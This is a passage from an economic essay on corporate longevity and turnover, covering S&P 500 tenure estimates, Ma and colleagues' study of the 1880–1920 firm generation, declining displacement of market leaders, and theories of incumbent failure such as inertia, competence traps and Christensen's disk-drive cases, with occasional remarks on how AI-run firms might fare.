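Statista's *Average company lifespan on Standard and Poor's 500 Index* labels the series a seven-year rolling average. The early figures of 33 and 61 years must be projections, most likely from replacement rates as in the formula above, rather than averages of time already served. Siegel and Schwartz, in *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies*, date the first 500-stock index to March 1957, so in 1965 no company had been in it for more than about eight years. Even the 90-stock index only went back to the 1920s. The editors who introduced an excerpt from Foster and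 Kaplan's book likewise called the 1998 figure an "average anticipated tenure".

On this reading, the 61-year figure for 1958 measures the same thing as the 33-year figure for 1965, but is much less reliable. It implies only about eight replacements a year, and one more a year would cut it to 54 years. A seven-year window ending in 1958 would also consist mostly of years before the 500-stock index existed. Charts that begin in 1958 show a much larger drop than charts that begin in 1965 because of this one unreliable number.

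The editions do not agree well with each other either. Innosight's 2021 forecast gives 30 to 35 years for the late 1970s, while the early edition gives 25 for 1980. From 1990 to 2016 the published values ranged from 18 to 24 years with no obvious trend, except for Foster and Kaplan's figure of 10 years for 1998. Most of the decline had happened by 1990, so the forecasts of 14 and 12 years implied a steep new fall.

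That fall doesn't seem to have happened. A tenure of 14 years needs about 36 replacements a year, and the S&P 500 had 20 in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020. The nearly 800 changes that Preston counts between 1995 and mid-2025 come to about 26 a year, or a tenure of 19 years. Two figures from the bank Goldman Sachs imply a slightly longer tenure. Ro (2024), in *The S&P 500 experiences a ton of turnover*, quotes its finding that 36 percent of members changed in an average ten-year period since 1980. Cryptopolitan's *S&P 500 sees declining company stability with average tenure under 20 years* quotes a Goldman note of January 2026 that gives an average turnover of 20 percent over five years. At a constant hazard, the share of members remaining after t years is exp(−t / T), where T is the mean tenure. A share of 0.64 after ten years and a share of 0.80 after five both give T = 22.4 years.

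Tenure in 2025–2026 was thus probably about 20 years, close to its level in 1990. This estimate is based on long-run averages, which could miss a very recent change, but nothing in them suggests a tenure of 14 years. By 2021, Innosight had raised its forecast to between 15 and 20 years during the 2020s.

Recent publications nevertheless continue to report the decline. Apollo's *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining* plots 15 years for 2026 and cites Innosight's forecast among its sources, so the latest point in its series of estimates is a prediction. IMD's *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (2026) states that the average S&P 500 company "now lasts under 20 years", which confuses a company's time in the index with its lifespan.

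Innosight also forecast, in the early edition, that new firms would replace 75 percent of the S&P 500 companies of 2011 by 2027. It probably got this figure by multiplying 23 replacements a year by 16 years, which gives 368 companies, or 74 percent. But some of the companies that leave will have joined after 2011. If every member were equally likely to leave, the same replacement rate would remove only 52 percent of the original group.

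### What drives turnover

The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin and colleagues found that S&P 500 turnover correlated fairly well with an index of innovation but even better with merger activity, according to work excerpted in The Acquirer's Multiple (2020). New technology can itself prompt mergers, but so can cheap capital and high share prices. Mauboussin and colleagues thought turnover was rising only modestly. They said that it came in waves and that changes in the lists' criteria distorted the results. They classed about a third of removals from the S&P 500 as failures, meaning companies with poor returns, whether or not they went bankrupt.

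The clearest example of a rule change is in the Fortune 500, which included only industrial companies until the mid-1990s, when *Fortune* added banks, insurers, retailers, utilities and other services. In *What Does Fortune 500 Turnover Mean?*, Stangler and Arbesman (2012) found a median of 29 replacements a year from 1955 to 1993 and 39 from 1995 to 2011. By the formula above, tenure fell from about 17 years to 13. Some of that fall was real, because turnover had been rising since 1980, before the list changed. But the later list covered more industries, and in nearly every year after service companies joined, they accounted for more of the entries and exits than industrial companies did.

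Stangler and Arbesman also found that companies often return to the list. By their count, 1,332 companies had joined and left once, 248 had done so twice, and one had left 14 times. A company ranked near 500th can add to turnover year after year without anything important happening to it. They concluded that turnover is an unreliable economic indicator and that clusters of events in particular sectors may cause more of it than broad trends do.

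Mind Matters (2021) raises a different objection, that American productivity growth has slowed over many decades and that the 2010s were its worst decade since the early nineteenth century. If high turnover came mainly from companies with better technology displacing others, productivity should have grown faster. This makes turnover a doubtful measure of innovation, though it does not show that any particular company fell for another reason.

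Listed companies have also been getting older. Lamont, in *America's geriatric stock market*, finds that their average time since listing rose between 1980 and 2025, whether or not he weighted companies by market value. On the weighted measure, the typical company has been listed about as long as Microsoft, which went public 40 years ago. The main cause is a shortage of new listings. Companies listed for less than three years made up 1.3 percent of the market's value in November 2025, against a historical average of 4.6 percent. Rising age therefore does not prove that old companies have become better at surviving, and an index can still have steady turnover if the companies that join it are old. But rising age fits poorly with the idea that young companies are replacing old ones ever faster.

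### The generation of 1880–1920

The best study of which companies stay at the top is *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025), which follows companies through mergers and name changes instead of counting names on a list. It uses the Fortune 1,000 for 2018, the first Fortune 500 from 1955, and a list of the 500 largest American industrial companies of 1917. The team researched when each business began operating, because incorporation dates often make old companies look young.

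Ma and colleagues compared the 388 industrial companies (manufacturers and mining companies) on the 2018 list with the top 388 of 1955. Of the 1955 group, 21 percent were still on the list in 2018. Another 21 percent survived through an acquirer on the list, as Quaker Oats did inside PepsiCo. Foreign companies, which *Fortune* does not rank, had bought a further 22 percent. The remaining 36 percent had closed, shrunk or gone elsewhere. Some of the companies counted as surviving through an acquirer were in trouble when they were sold. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide after accidents and poor results, and National Steel was sold in bankruptcy.

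The 21 percent is about twice the share in the popular comparison, where 53 of 500 companies remained. The popular count includes a 1955 manufacturer only if it ranked in a 2018 top 500 that also includes banks, retailers and insurers. Ma and colleagues required a place in the top 1,000, which allows more for the growth of other sectors.

Companies founded between about 1880 and 1920 were the largest cohort among the top industrial companies in 1917, 1955 and 2018, even though most individual companies left the top group. The median age of the top companies rose from 30 in 1917 to 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. Many of the later leaders were "late bloomers", such as Clorox, Harley-Davidson and Xerox, that rose into the top group after 1955. Of the top 388 companies in 2018, 137 dated from 1880–1920, but only 50 of those had been in the top 388 in 1955.

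An older study of the same period, *Stages in Corporate Stability and the Risks of Corporate Failure* (1975), suggests that this group became more stable after 1923. It counts 40 failures among the top 100 industrial companies between 1919 and 1969, seven of them by 1923, so the rate fell from 1.75 a year in the first four years to about 0.7 a year afterwards. By the 1970s some economists were calling the large companies at the core of the economy "eternal", which was as much of an exaggeration as later claims that corporate lifespans were collapsing.

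Germany had a similar generation of lasting industrial companies, so American regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Britain had no such generation despite heavy military spending in the world wars, so that spending is unlikely to be the whole explanation either.

The median age of the 50 largest retail and wholesale companies in the United States rose much less, from 62 in 1956 to 75 in 2018, and newer generations of companies kept displacing older ones. Only nine of the top 50 from the mid-1950s were still in the top 50 in 2018, though Macy's alone had bought eight of the others.

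### A model of lasting cohorts

To explain how a generation can last while its members change, Ma and colleagues extended a standard model of competition by the economist Hugo Hopenhayn. New firms pay a cost to enter, discover how productive they are, and leave if they no longer expect to cover their overheads. The productivity z of a firm aged a is given by

log z = log e + ζa + u,

where e is a permanent quality fixed at birth, ζ is the rate at which the firm learns from experience, and u is luck. Each year the firm keeps 91.5 percent of last year's u and receives a new random shock. Half the effect of a lucky break is gone in about eight years, which is why individual firms keep rising and falling.

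The model then adds an industrial revolution. Traditional firms produce with labour n alone, and modern ones also use capital k:

traditional output = z × n^0.64

modern output = z × k^0.144 × n^0.64

Doubling the inputs raises output by 56 percent in a traditional firm and by 72 percent in a modern one, so modern firms can profitably grow much larger. Adopting the modern technology initially takes 27,000 units of labour, while the median firm has about nine. This requirement falls to 8,000 between 1860 and 1899. Ma and colleagues assume that only new firms can adopt the technology because established ones are too rigid to change.

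As the cost of adopting the technology falls, many new firms enter and the strongest adopt it. Once the cost stops falling, fewer firms enter because the large modern firms already supply most of the market. The early firms also keep learning. The fitted rate is only 0.3 percent a year, but it compounds to a productivity advantage of about 35 percent over a century. At given prices, a modern firm with that advantage would choose to be about four times as large. When Ma and colleagues set learning to zero, the 1880–1920 generation was still visible in 2018 but was no longer the largest. When they spread the fall in adoption costs over more than a hundred years, no such generation formed, which may be what happened in Britain.

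Two rival explanations did worse. Fast growth in manufacturing until 1970 would have made the 1960s the most common founding decade. Rising costs of entry would have protected firms founded in the early 1800s as well as those dating from 1900, and enough random turnover to remove the older firms would have left almost no company at the top from 1955 to 2018.

Ma and colleagues chose the model's parameters partly to match the median ages and the generation's share of top firms, so its success on those is not independent evidence. The model also roughly reproduced the overlap between the 1955 and 2018 lists, which is stronger evidence because they had not targeted it. However, the results depend heavily on the assumption that incumbents can't adopt the new technology. If they could, newcomers would have less of an advantage. In retail the fitted learning rate was almost zero, and Ma and colleagues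 suggest that efficiency is hard to spread across many shops or easy for rivals to imitate.

A technological revolution can thus give the firms founded during it an advantage that long outlasts most of the individual firms. In the model, that generation still stands out 250 years after the shock, even with competitive markets, and the age pattern takes about 500 years to stabilize. Service companies may be forming a similar generation. The founding dates of the leading ones cluster in the 1960s to 1980s, and the median age of large service companies rose from 31 in 1995 to 43 in 2018, but Ma and colleagues think it will take several more decades to tell.

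For AI-run firms, this history supports the weaker form of the persistence argument, in which power moves among them but does not return to the kind of firm they replaced. Whether the first AI-run firms would also keep an advantage over later ones depends on whether rivals can copy what they learn. If the learning stays inside each firm, the industrial pattern is the closer precedent. If rivals can copy it as easily as they can copy model weights, AI-run firms may turn over more like retailers.

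## Market leaders and new firms since 1980

Market leaders in most American industries have become harder to displace since about 2000, and new companies made up a shrinking share of all firms from the 1980s to the mid-2010s. Both trends weaken the reassuring reply to the argument about AI-run organizations, because that reply depends on newcomers overtaking incumbents. Studies that rank each company against its direct competitors are better evidence of how often this happens than lists such as the Fortune 500, which pool all industries.

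### Three measures that can move separately

Business dynamism is the rate at which firms open, grow, shrink and close, and workers move between them. Concentration is the share of sales or assets that the largest firms hold. Leader persistence is the chance that a firm at the top of its industry will still be there some years later.

Suppose the same four paint companies hold 40 percent of their market in both 1980 and 2020. Concentration has not changed, and no leader has lost its place. In the shoe market, the top four also hold 40 percent in 1980, but by 2020 four other companies have replaced them and hold 60 percent, so concentration has risen by half despite the turnover. Dynamism, the rate at which firms open and close, can differ from both concentration and turnover among leaders, since hundreds of small paint firms might open and close each year without any of them reaching the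 top four.

### New firms before and after 2020

*The Surprising Slowdown in Startups* (Colvin, 2016) summarizes research by the economists Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and their colleagues. The start-up rate, meaning new companies as a share of all companies in a given year, fell from 14 percent to about 8 percent over some 30 years. The number of start-ups also fell, from 523,720 in 1997 to 438,867 in 2016, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2020).

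Job reallocation also slowed over these decades. It is the number of jobs that new and growing workplaces add plus the number that shrinking and closing ones cut. In the last quarter of 2025, workplaces added 7.8 million jobs and cut 7.2 million, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), so reallocation was 15 million jobs and the net gain was 0.6 million.

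One reason for the slowdown is that productive firms grow more slowly than they used to. *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023) reports that after 2000, firms grew only half as fast as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s. Their growth matters more to market leaders than the number of start-ups does, because a start-up has to become large before it can threaten them.

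The long decline in new firms reversed in 2020. *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?* (Decker, 2025) reports that applications to start the kinds of business most likely to hire rose by 35 percent. New firms created 1.9 million jobs a year from 2022 to 2024, the most since 2007.

More recently, business applications have grown without a matching rise in planned hiring. Axios reports an average of 470,000 applications a month in 2025, about 66 percent above the pre-pandemic level. But applications from founders who planned to pay wages fell back to their earlier level that year and went lower in 2026. Total applications reached a record 3.23 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs* (2026). Many of the newest businesses therefore seem to consist of one person. The Federal Reserve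 staff paper *New US Business Establishments Surging or Stalling* (2026) points out that official sources disagree about how many new workplaces have opened, so the size of the earlier surge is also uncertain.

### A century of rising concentration

Corporate concentration in the United States has risen for at least a hundred years. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitized tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 that group American corporations by size. The largest 0.1 percent of corporations held 47 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88 percent by the end of the period. Most of the increase came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and later in services, retail and wholesale.

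The top 0.1 percent includes thousands of companies, so these figures don't show a few giants taking over. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends. Profits also did not rise as a share of sales over the century, though one might expect them to have risen if large companies had steadily gained the power to overcharge.

Economists disagree about whether rising national concentration means less competition for customers. Suppose three towns of equal size each have one independent shop, and a national chain opens a branch in every town and takes half of the trade. The largest firm's share of national sales rises from 33 to 50 percent, but the largest firm's share within each town falls from 100 to 50 percent, and shoppers gain a choice. *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown* (Olmstead-Rumsey, 2022) cites two studies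 that found falling local concentration while national concentration rose. It also cites evidence that concentration in manufacturing has been stable once foreign competitors are counted.

The dispute matters more for prices than for political power. In the three-town example, shoppers are better off, but one company now has the money and national presence to lobby a government, which none of the independent shops had.

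### How often leaders lose their place

In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) ranked the firms in each industry by sales and calculated the chance that a firm in the top four would no longer be there four years later. According to Michel's summary in *Recent Research*, displacement became more common until about 2000 and then fell sharply, and among the top 100 firms it reached lows last seen in the 1970s.

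Bessen gives a four-year displacement rate for banks of 14.9 percent in the 1990s and 10.1 percent in the 2010s. At a constant hazard, that is 4.0 percent a year in the 1990s, or an average stay in the top four of about 25 years, and 2.7 percent a year in the 2010s, or about 38 years. Across all industries, Bessen puts the displacement rate at half its level in 2000.

The top position in an industry changes hands more often than membership of the top four, but it has also become more secure. Olmstead-Rumsey found that 15 percent of industries had a new largest firm each year in the late 1990s, compared with 9 percent more recently. At those rates, a firm would remain the largest for about eleven years on average, up from about seven. The largest firm's average share of sales among listed firms in its industry rose from around 40 percent in the 1990s to over 50 percent in 2017.

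The trend before 2000 is less certain. The strategy researcher Bennett finds that a company's chance of staying in the top ranks from one year to the next has climbed steadily since the 1970s, whereas Bessen and colleagues find that leaders became less secure until 2000. Both find that leaders have been more secure since then. These series provide little evidence about the mid-2020s, but Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 105 studies of whether innovation has become less disruptive and found that most of the evidence, including that on the displacement of firms, points to a decline in disruption, with rebounds in some fields.

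### Why leaders became more secure

The start-up rate was already falling in the 1980s, displacement fell only after 2000, and concentration has been rising since at least the 1930s. Because these trends began at different times, probably no single cause explains all of them.

Bessen attributes the fall in displacement to software that large companies build for their own use. It costs a lot to create but little to extend to one more product or customer. Suppose a system costs $10 million a year and saves $1 on every item sold. A chain that sells 100 million items would gain $90 million a year, while a newcomer that sells one million would lose $9 million. In *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, De Ridder (2024) built a model around this difference and estimated it with French and American data. In the model, firms that are good at using software gain an advantage that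 deters others from entering. Productivity rises at first, but its growth later slows.

Bessen and colleagues compared top firms with second-tier firms to see which differences had widened as displacement fell. The gap in spending on proprietary software had grown enormously, while the gaps in mergers, economies of scale and lobbying had not changed at a time that could explain the fall. A company that expects to stay on top has more reason to invest in software, so causation could run the other way. Bessen and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the effect of software appears to be causal.

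Cheaper software did not help smaller firms catch up. Bessen and Wang (2024), in *The Intangible Divide*, used confidential census data covering roughly 2008 to 2018. The price of software had been falling by 5.4 percent a year relative to that of buildings, yet a few hundred firms accounted for over 90 percent of the growth in software and research investment, and the share of firms that made no such investment grew. Bessen and Wang argue that heavy investment by one firm makes its rivals' investments less worthwhile because they become obsolete sooner. For example, Walmart advertised online for 4,131 software developers between 2013 and 2018, while the discount chain Dollar General advertised for 18. Dollar General competes by having small shops close to its customers, because any new product line it added would probably compete with Walmart's.

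The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates favour a different explanation, that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leaders to followers. When followers can't copy the leader, the gap between them widens, and followers invest less because they have little hope of closing it. In EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), they report that slower diffusion can account for most of the trends in their model. They also point out that patents increasingly cite earlier patents by the same company. This explanation partly overlaps with Bessen's, since complex private software is hard to copy.

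Olmstead-Rumsey objects that Akcigit and Ates infer slower diffusion from falling entry, which could have other causes. She proposes that smaller firms now have fewer big ideas. Using share prices to value patents, she found that a typical new patent added more value to a smaller firm's existing stock of patents in the 1990s, and much less after 2000. In her model, this change explains the whole rise in concentration between the 1990s and the 2000s. She suggests that the spread of information technology in the 1990s gave smaller firms unusual opportunities that later ran out.

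Large firms have also become more inventive, which complicates the claim that they mainly block other firms. ITIF's *Mega Firms Are More Crucial Than Ever for Innovation* (2023) summarizes research on the 50 largest listed companies by sales. Their share of patents in new technologies fell from about 16 percent in the early 1980s to 8 percent in 2000, then recovered fully by 2016.

Weak antitrust enforcement would make leaders safer by letting them buy their challengers. But acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and have since held steady at about 0.6 a year, so their number can't explain the later fall in displacement. Leaders could still have shifted towards buying more dangerous rivals. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) argues that American policy is unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown, because many developed countries have slowed in similar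 ways.

The IMF article puts more weight on population growth, which has fallen steeply in the United States since the 1960s. When the population grows slowly, there are fewer new workers and customers, so fewer firms start. This fits the long decline in the start-up rate well, but it doesn't fit the displacement of market leaders, who were becoming less secure until 2000 even though population growth was already well below its earlier level. Slower population growth also can't explain why applications surged in 2020.

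The economist David Autor and his colleagues argue that concentration can result from more competition. If customers can compare prices easily, they move to the most efficient companies, which become "superstars". Profits have not risen over the long run, which fits this theory. Olmstead-Rumsey tested it in her model and found that greater price sensitivity could produce both rising concentration and slower productivity growth, but that it matched the data less well than an explanation based on the decline in smaller firms' patents. The theory also doesn't explain why today's superstars should be harder to overtake, since customers who switch easily should also switch to a better newcomer.

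Private software best fits the timing of the fall in displacement, and slower population growth is a plausible cause of much of the earlier fall in start-ups. Concentration began rising long before either could have mattered much, which suggests that the advantages of large scale have been growing for a century.

### Whether lasting leaders slow a country's growth

Kathy Fogel, Randall Morck and Bernard Yeung studied whether economies grow more slowly when the same companies stay on top. An early version of their study, *Corporate Stability and Economic Growth* (He, Morck and Yeung, 2003), compares the ten largest employers in each of 52 countries in 1975 and 1996. Its main index of stability is

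Φ = Σ δᵢLᵢ / Σ Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the number of people that firm i employed in 1996, and δᵢ is 1 if the firm was in the top ten in both years and 0 otherwise. Japan scored 0.77, the United States 0.51 and Argentina 0.23. In the American case, 51 percent of the people working for the top ten firms of 1996 worked for firms that had also been in the top ten in 1975.

Countries with less stable top-ten lists had faster growth in income per person from 1990 to 2000, after adjustment for initial income, education and capital. The difference came mostly from productivity growth in rich countries and from faster accumulation of capital in developing countries. He and his colleagues also built indexes that count an old leader as a survivor if it kept growing after newcomers pushed it out of the top ten. They concluded that growth depends more on the rise of new large firms than on the prosperity of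 old ones.

This correlation does not prove that stable leaders cause slow growth. The two periods overlap, and a fast-growing economy will produce new large employers whatever the reason for its growth. Stability was also higher in countries with larger governments and in those that relied more on banks than on stock markets for finance, and either factor could affect growth directly. He and his colleagues suspect that established firms use political influence to protect themselves, but a comparison of 52 countries at two dates can't show whether they do.

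Ranking companies by employment is another limitation, because a firm that automates its work can drop out of the top ten while gaining sales and influence. A company run entirely by AI would never appear on such a list.

### AI, incumbents and entrants so far

AI seems to have made it easier to start a business, but there is little sign yet that it helps new businesses overtake large ones. Bank of America Institute's *New generation of business formation* finds that the gap between all business applications and those from businesses that plan to pay wages is widest in the information sector, which includes software and media. It concludes that AI is probably contributing, presumably because founders can use it instead of hiring their first employees. Monthly applications in that sector had reached 10,974 by early 2026, about twice their 2010s average (O'Trakoun 2026, *Application Accepted*).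 This evidence is indirect because none of these figures shows which founders use AI.

Established companies have been expanding in technology too. Decker found that in the leading technology sectors, workplace openings rose further above their pre-pandemic pace among existing firms than among new ones. He thinks AI and remote work probably contributed to growth in both groups.

The earlier research supports two different forecasts for AI. If Olmstead-Rumsey is right about the 1990s, a powerful new technology gives challengers an opening, and AI could make leaders less secure for a decade or so, until the opportunities run out. Bessen and Wang's findings suggest that cheaper AI might not help challengers much. A company's return on AI depends partly on what its rivals spend, and when software became cheaper, the firms already investing heavily increased their lead.

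## Why established firms fail to adapt

Established companies often know about a new technology long before it hurts them, and sometimes they invented it. *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?* (Crouzet, He and colleagues, 2025) cites Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, and Xerox, which invented the personal computer, but neither commercialized its invention.

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why established firms fail to adapt. Structural inertia is the tendency of an organization to change more slowly than its surroundings. A competence trap occurs when skill at an existing method leads an organization to neglect a better one it has not yet learned. In disruptive innovation, a company's best customers don't want the new product at first, so the company has little reason to make it until newcomers have a long lead. Companies run by AI could avoid only the causes that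 depend on people.

### Structural inertia

The sociologist Michael Hannan doubted that organizations can change easily, since so many of them fail. He thought inertia was a by-product of the predictable routines that make organizations reliable (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2002). He and John Freeman set out the full argument in 1984. Customers, lenders and employees prefer an organization that delivers consistent quality and can account for what it does. To do this, an organization needs a structure that stays stable over time, which Kelly and Amburgey (1991) call a reproducible structure. It gets one by formalizing its goals and standardizing its work, which also makes it hard to change.

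Hannan and Freeman thought that changes to an organization's core, meaning its mission, lines of authority, main technology and marketing strategy, were especially dangerous. A company that changes its core gives up working routines before their replacements work properly, so it temporarily faces the liability of newness again. One change also tends to force others. A factory that adopts a new production method may need different suppliers, training and pay. Among American car makers between 1885 and 1981, the process of changing the core raised the risk of failure.

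If reorganizing makes a company more likely to fail, rigid companies can come to dominate an industry without any company becoming more rigid. Suppose an industry has 500 flexible companies, which reorganize every second year, and 500 rigid ones, which never do. Every company has a 5 percent risk of failing each year, and reorganizing adds 20 percentage points to that risk in the year it happens. After ten years, about 92 flexible companies and 299 rigid ones remain, so the rigid share has risen from half to about three-quarters. The example assumes that reorganizing brings no benefit. If the market then changes so much that only reorganized companies can survive, most of the industry will be poorly prepared to respond.

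Inertia can also harm a firm when competition has not increased. In *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos trace the liability of obsolescence to customers' tastes, which can change faster than an ageing producer adapts. They tested the idea on American microbreweries and brewpubs and found that brewpubs become obsolete in this way. The evidence comes from one small industry, but the mechanism would apply to any producer that adapts more slowly as it ages.

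An AI-run company would also need to be reliable, and its procedures would still depend on one another. It might reorganize faster, because it would not have to wait for hundreds of people to learn new roles.

### Competence traps

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how sensible decisions can lead to a competency trap. An organization uses the method that gives the best results, and its growing skill with that method makes the method look even better. The organization therefore never gets enough practice with a superior method to make it worth using.

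The trap follows from the learning curve, which engineers first measured in aircraft production in the 1930s. The labour cost of the nth aircraft is approximately

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a),

where C₁ is the cost of the first aircraft and a measures how quickly costs fall with practice.

Suppose a company's first unit costs $100 with its old method and $60 with a new one, and that with either method the nth unit costs n^−0.2 times as much as the first. The new method is 40 percent cheaper at any given level of practice. But the company has already made 1,000 units the old way, so its next unit will cost about $25 with the old method and $60 with the new one. If it compares only the cost of the next unit, it will choose the old method every time.

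| Units already made the old way | Next unit, old method | First unit, new method | Practice the new method needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $25.10 | $60 | 78 units |
| 2,000 | $21.90 | $60 | 156 units |
| 10,000 | $15.80 | $60 | 778 units |

The old method is cheaper at every step, and by a growing margin. Yet a company that switched after 1,000 units would recover its losses after another 260 or so. Over the next 1,000 units it would spend about $18,800, compared with $23,300 if it had kept the old method. A manager who could foresee both learning curves would switch immediately, but nobody knows the new method's curve until someone has paid to gain experience with it.

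Levitt and March point out that a competence trap is unlikely to last if the new method is much better than the old one. In the example, a new method that cost $20 for the first unit would beat the old one immediately. Learning to use the new method quickly also helps, because it shortens the period when that method is more expensive. But learning quickly about which method to choose makes the trap more likely, because the organization gives up on the new method after a few poor results.

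In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organizational theorist James March examined the balance between improving what an organization already does (exploitation) and trying new things (exploration). Exploitation brings more certain and earlier returns, so an organization that learns from results will tend to do too much of it. This works well in the short run but can be self-destructive in the long run.

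March also simulated an organization of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts about the world. The organization had an official set of beliefs, which its members gradually adopted, and it updated those beliefs by copying members who knew more than it did. Eventually everyone agreed, and nobody had anything new to teach. When March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of changing per period and kept the same members, the accuracy of the official beliefs rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance. When recruits with random beliefs replaced one member in ten each period, the organization stayed moderately accurate. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them were right where the organization was wrong.

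This result complicates the case for AI-run organizations, which treats the loss of experienced people purely as a weakness. In the simulation, if an organization's members never leave, its beliefs eventually become outdated as the world changes. However, March's simulated organization never observes the world directly, while a real company, whoever runs it, can check its beliefs against sales figures. An AI-run company could also create variety deliberately, for example by running several different models.

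Variation in performance matters most to companies that want to be the best in their field. March showed that as the number of competitors grows, a company's chance of coming first depends less on its average performance and more on this variation. A reliable company is therefore less likely to come first, although it is also unlikely to come last. The reliability that helps a company survive in Hannan and Freeman's theory may thus prevent it from leading its field.

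### Disruptive innovation in disk drives

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the business scholar Clayton Christensen examined why well-managed companies fail. He studied makers of hard disk drives because the product's generations are short, which is also why geneticists study fruit flies. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, the standard diameter of a drive shrank from 14 inches to 8, then to 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, and many leading companies fell behind at each change.

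Around 1980 the established companies made 14-inch disk drives for mainframes, the large computers that big organizations used. Mainframe manufacturers wanted drives that held 300 to 400 megabytes. The first 8-inch drives held at most 40 megabytes and cost more per megabyte. Mainframe manufacturers had no use for them, so the established companies kept improving their 14-inch drives.

New companies sold 8-inch drives to manufacturers of minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper computers. These buyers would pay more per megabyte for a smaller drive. The new companies used that income to improve their drives, and capacity grew faster than buyers' needs did.

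A product that improves faster than buyers' needs grow can close a large gap quickly. Suppose mainframe buyers need 100 units of capacity and their needs grow by 15 percent a year, while a small drive offers 40 units and improves by 40 percent a year. After five years the buyers need 201 units and the small drive offers 215. Something like this happened in the 1980s, when 8-inch drives became good enough for mainframes and took over that market. Christensen found that two-thirds of the established 14-inch drive companies never introduced an 8-inch drive, and all of them eventually left the industry.

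A similar thing happened to Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985, but its main customers wanted more capacity, and Seagate shelved the project. Christensen thought career concerns contributed to decisions like this, because a middle manager takes a personal risk by backing a product that no known customer wants.

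The 2.5-inch drive is an exception. A newcomer, Prairietek, introduced it, but Conner Peripherals, an established maker of 3.5-inch drives, soon took most of the market. Conner already sold to manufacturers of portable computers, and they wanted the smaller drive. An established company was evidently able to make a smaller drive when its existing customers asked for one.

### Tests of Christensen's theory

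In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked Christensen's published cases by asking experts on each industry whether four parts of his theory were true of it: the incumbents were steadily improving their products, the products had become better than customers needed, the incumbents could have responded to the newcomers but failed to, and the new product then harmed them. They report that only a small minority of the cases fit all four.

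Christensen et al. (2018) complain that the core concepts of disruption theory are widely misunderstood. This is a fair reply to people who call every successful start-up disruptive, but it is less convincing against King and Baatartogtokh, who used Christensen's own examples. Their test was strict, though, because it required each case to fit all four parts of the theory, and a theory can be right about disk drives even if it fits few other industries. In *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory*, Konno (2026) still considers it a powerful explanation of how high-performing companies lose market share to newer ones.

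The economist Mitsuru Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, returned to disk drives to measure three influences on incumbents' slowness. The working paper of the same name (Igami, 2013) reports that only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size of drive, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

Cannibalization, in which a company's new product takes sales from its old one, gives incumbents less reason to innovate than newcomers. Suppose a new drive would earn $8 million a year, but an incumbent that launched it would lose $5 million a year in profit on its old drives. The incumbent would gain only $3 million, while a newcomer would gain the full $8 million. If the launch cost $4 million a year, only the newcomer would have a reason to go ahead. Pre-emption gives incumbents a reason to launch early, because doing so may deter newcomers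 who would otherwise take their old customers anyway. The decision also depends on the cost of developing the new drive, which could be higher for incumbents if they are bureaucratic, or lower if their experience helps.

Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard drives between 1981 and 1998. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and therefore how much profit from its older drives a company risked by launching the new one. He inferred the cost of launching from when companies entered, switched or left. He then simulated the industry again with companies ignoring one influence at a time.

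Cannibalization accounted for at least 57 percent of the innovation gap between incumbents and newcomers. Incumbents were slow to innovate even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt rivals and could develop the new drives at substantially lower cost. Igami suggests that researchers may have mistaken much of this effect for organizational inertia.

The model assumes companies correctly foresee demand and costs, so it can't include managers' misjudgments as a separate cause. The result may also not apply to earlier changes in drive size, because 8-inch drives at first took hardly any sales from 14-inch ones, whereas 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives competed for the same desktop computers.

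If Igami is right, better managers would not have prevented most of the delay in launching the new product. An AI that maximized profit would make the same calculation as a competent human, and might serve shareholders well by profiting from the old product until the company closed. An AI that gave more weight to the company's survival would probably launch the new product sooner, at some cost to shareholders.

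Customers don't explain every case in which a new technology defeats established companies. *The Other Disruption* (2017) describes Rebecca Henderson's research on photolithography aligners, machines used to make computer chips. Aligners went through four waves of disruptive change while their prices stayed stable, so no cheap product was entering at the bottom of the market. Instead, the way the machine's parts fitted together changed. A company with a separate team for each part can find such a change hard to handle, even if its customers want it.

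### Old rules and new kinds of work

Crouzet and his colleagues, who include Ma, provide the broadest recent evidence on when old firms fail to adapt. They asked which technologies cause old firms trouble, whereas Ma and colleagues, in the model of industrial generations described earlier, assumed that established firms could not adopt a revolutionary technology.

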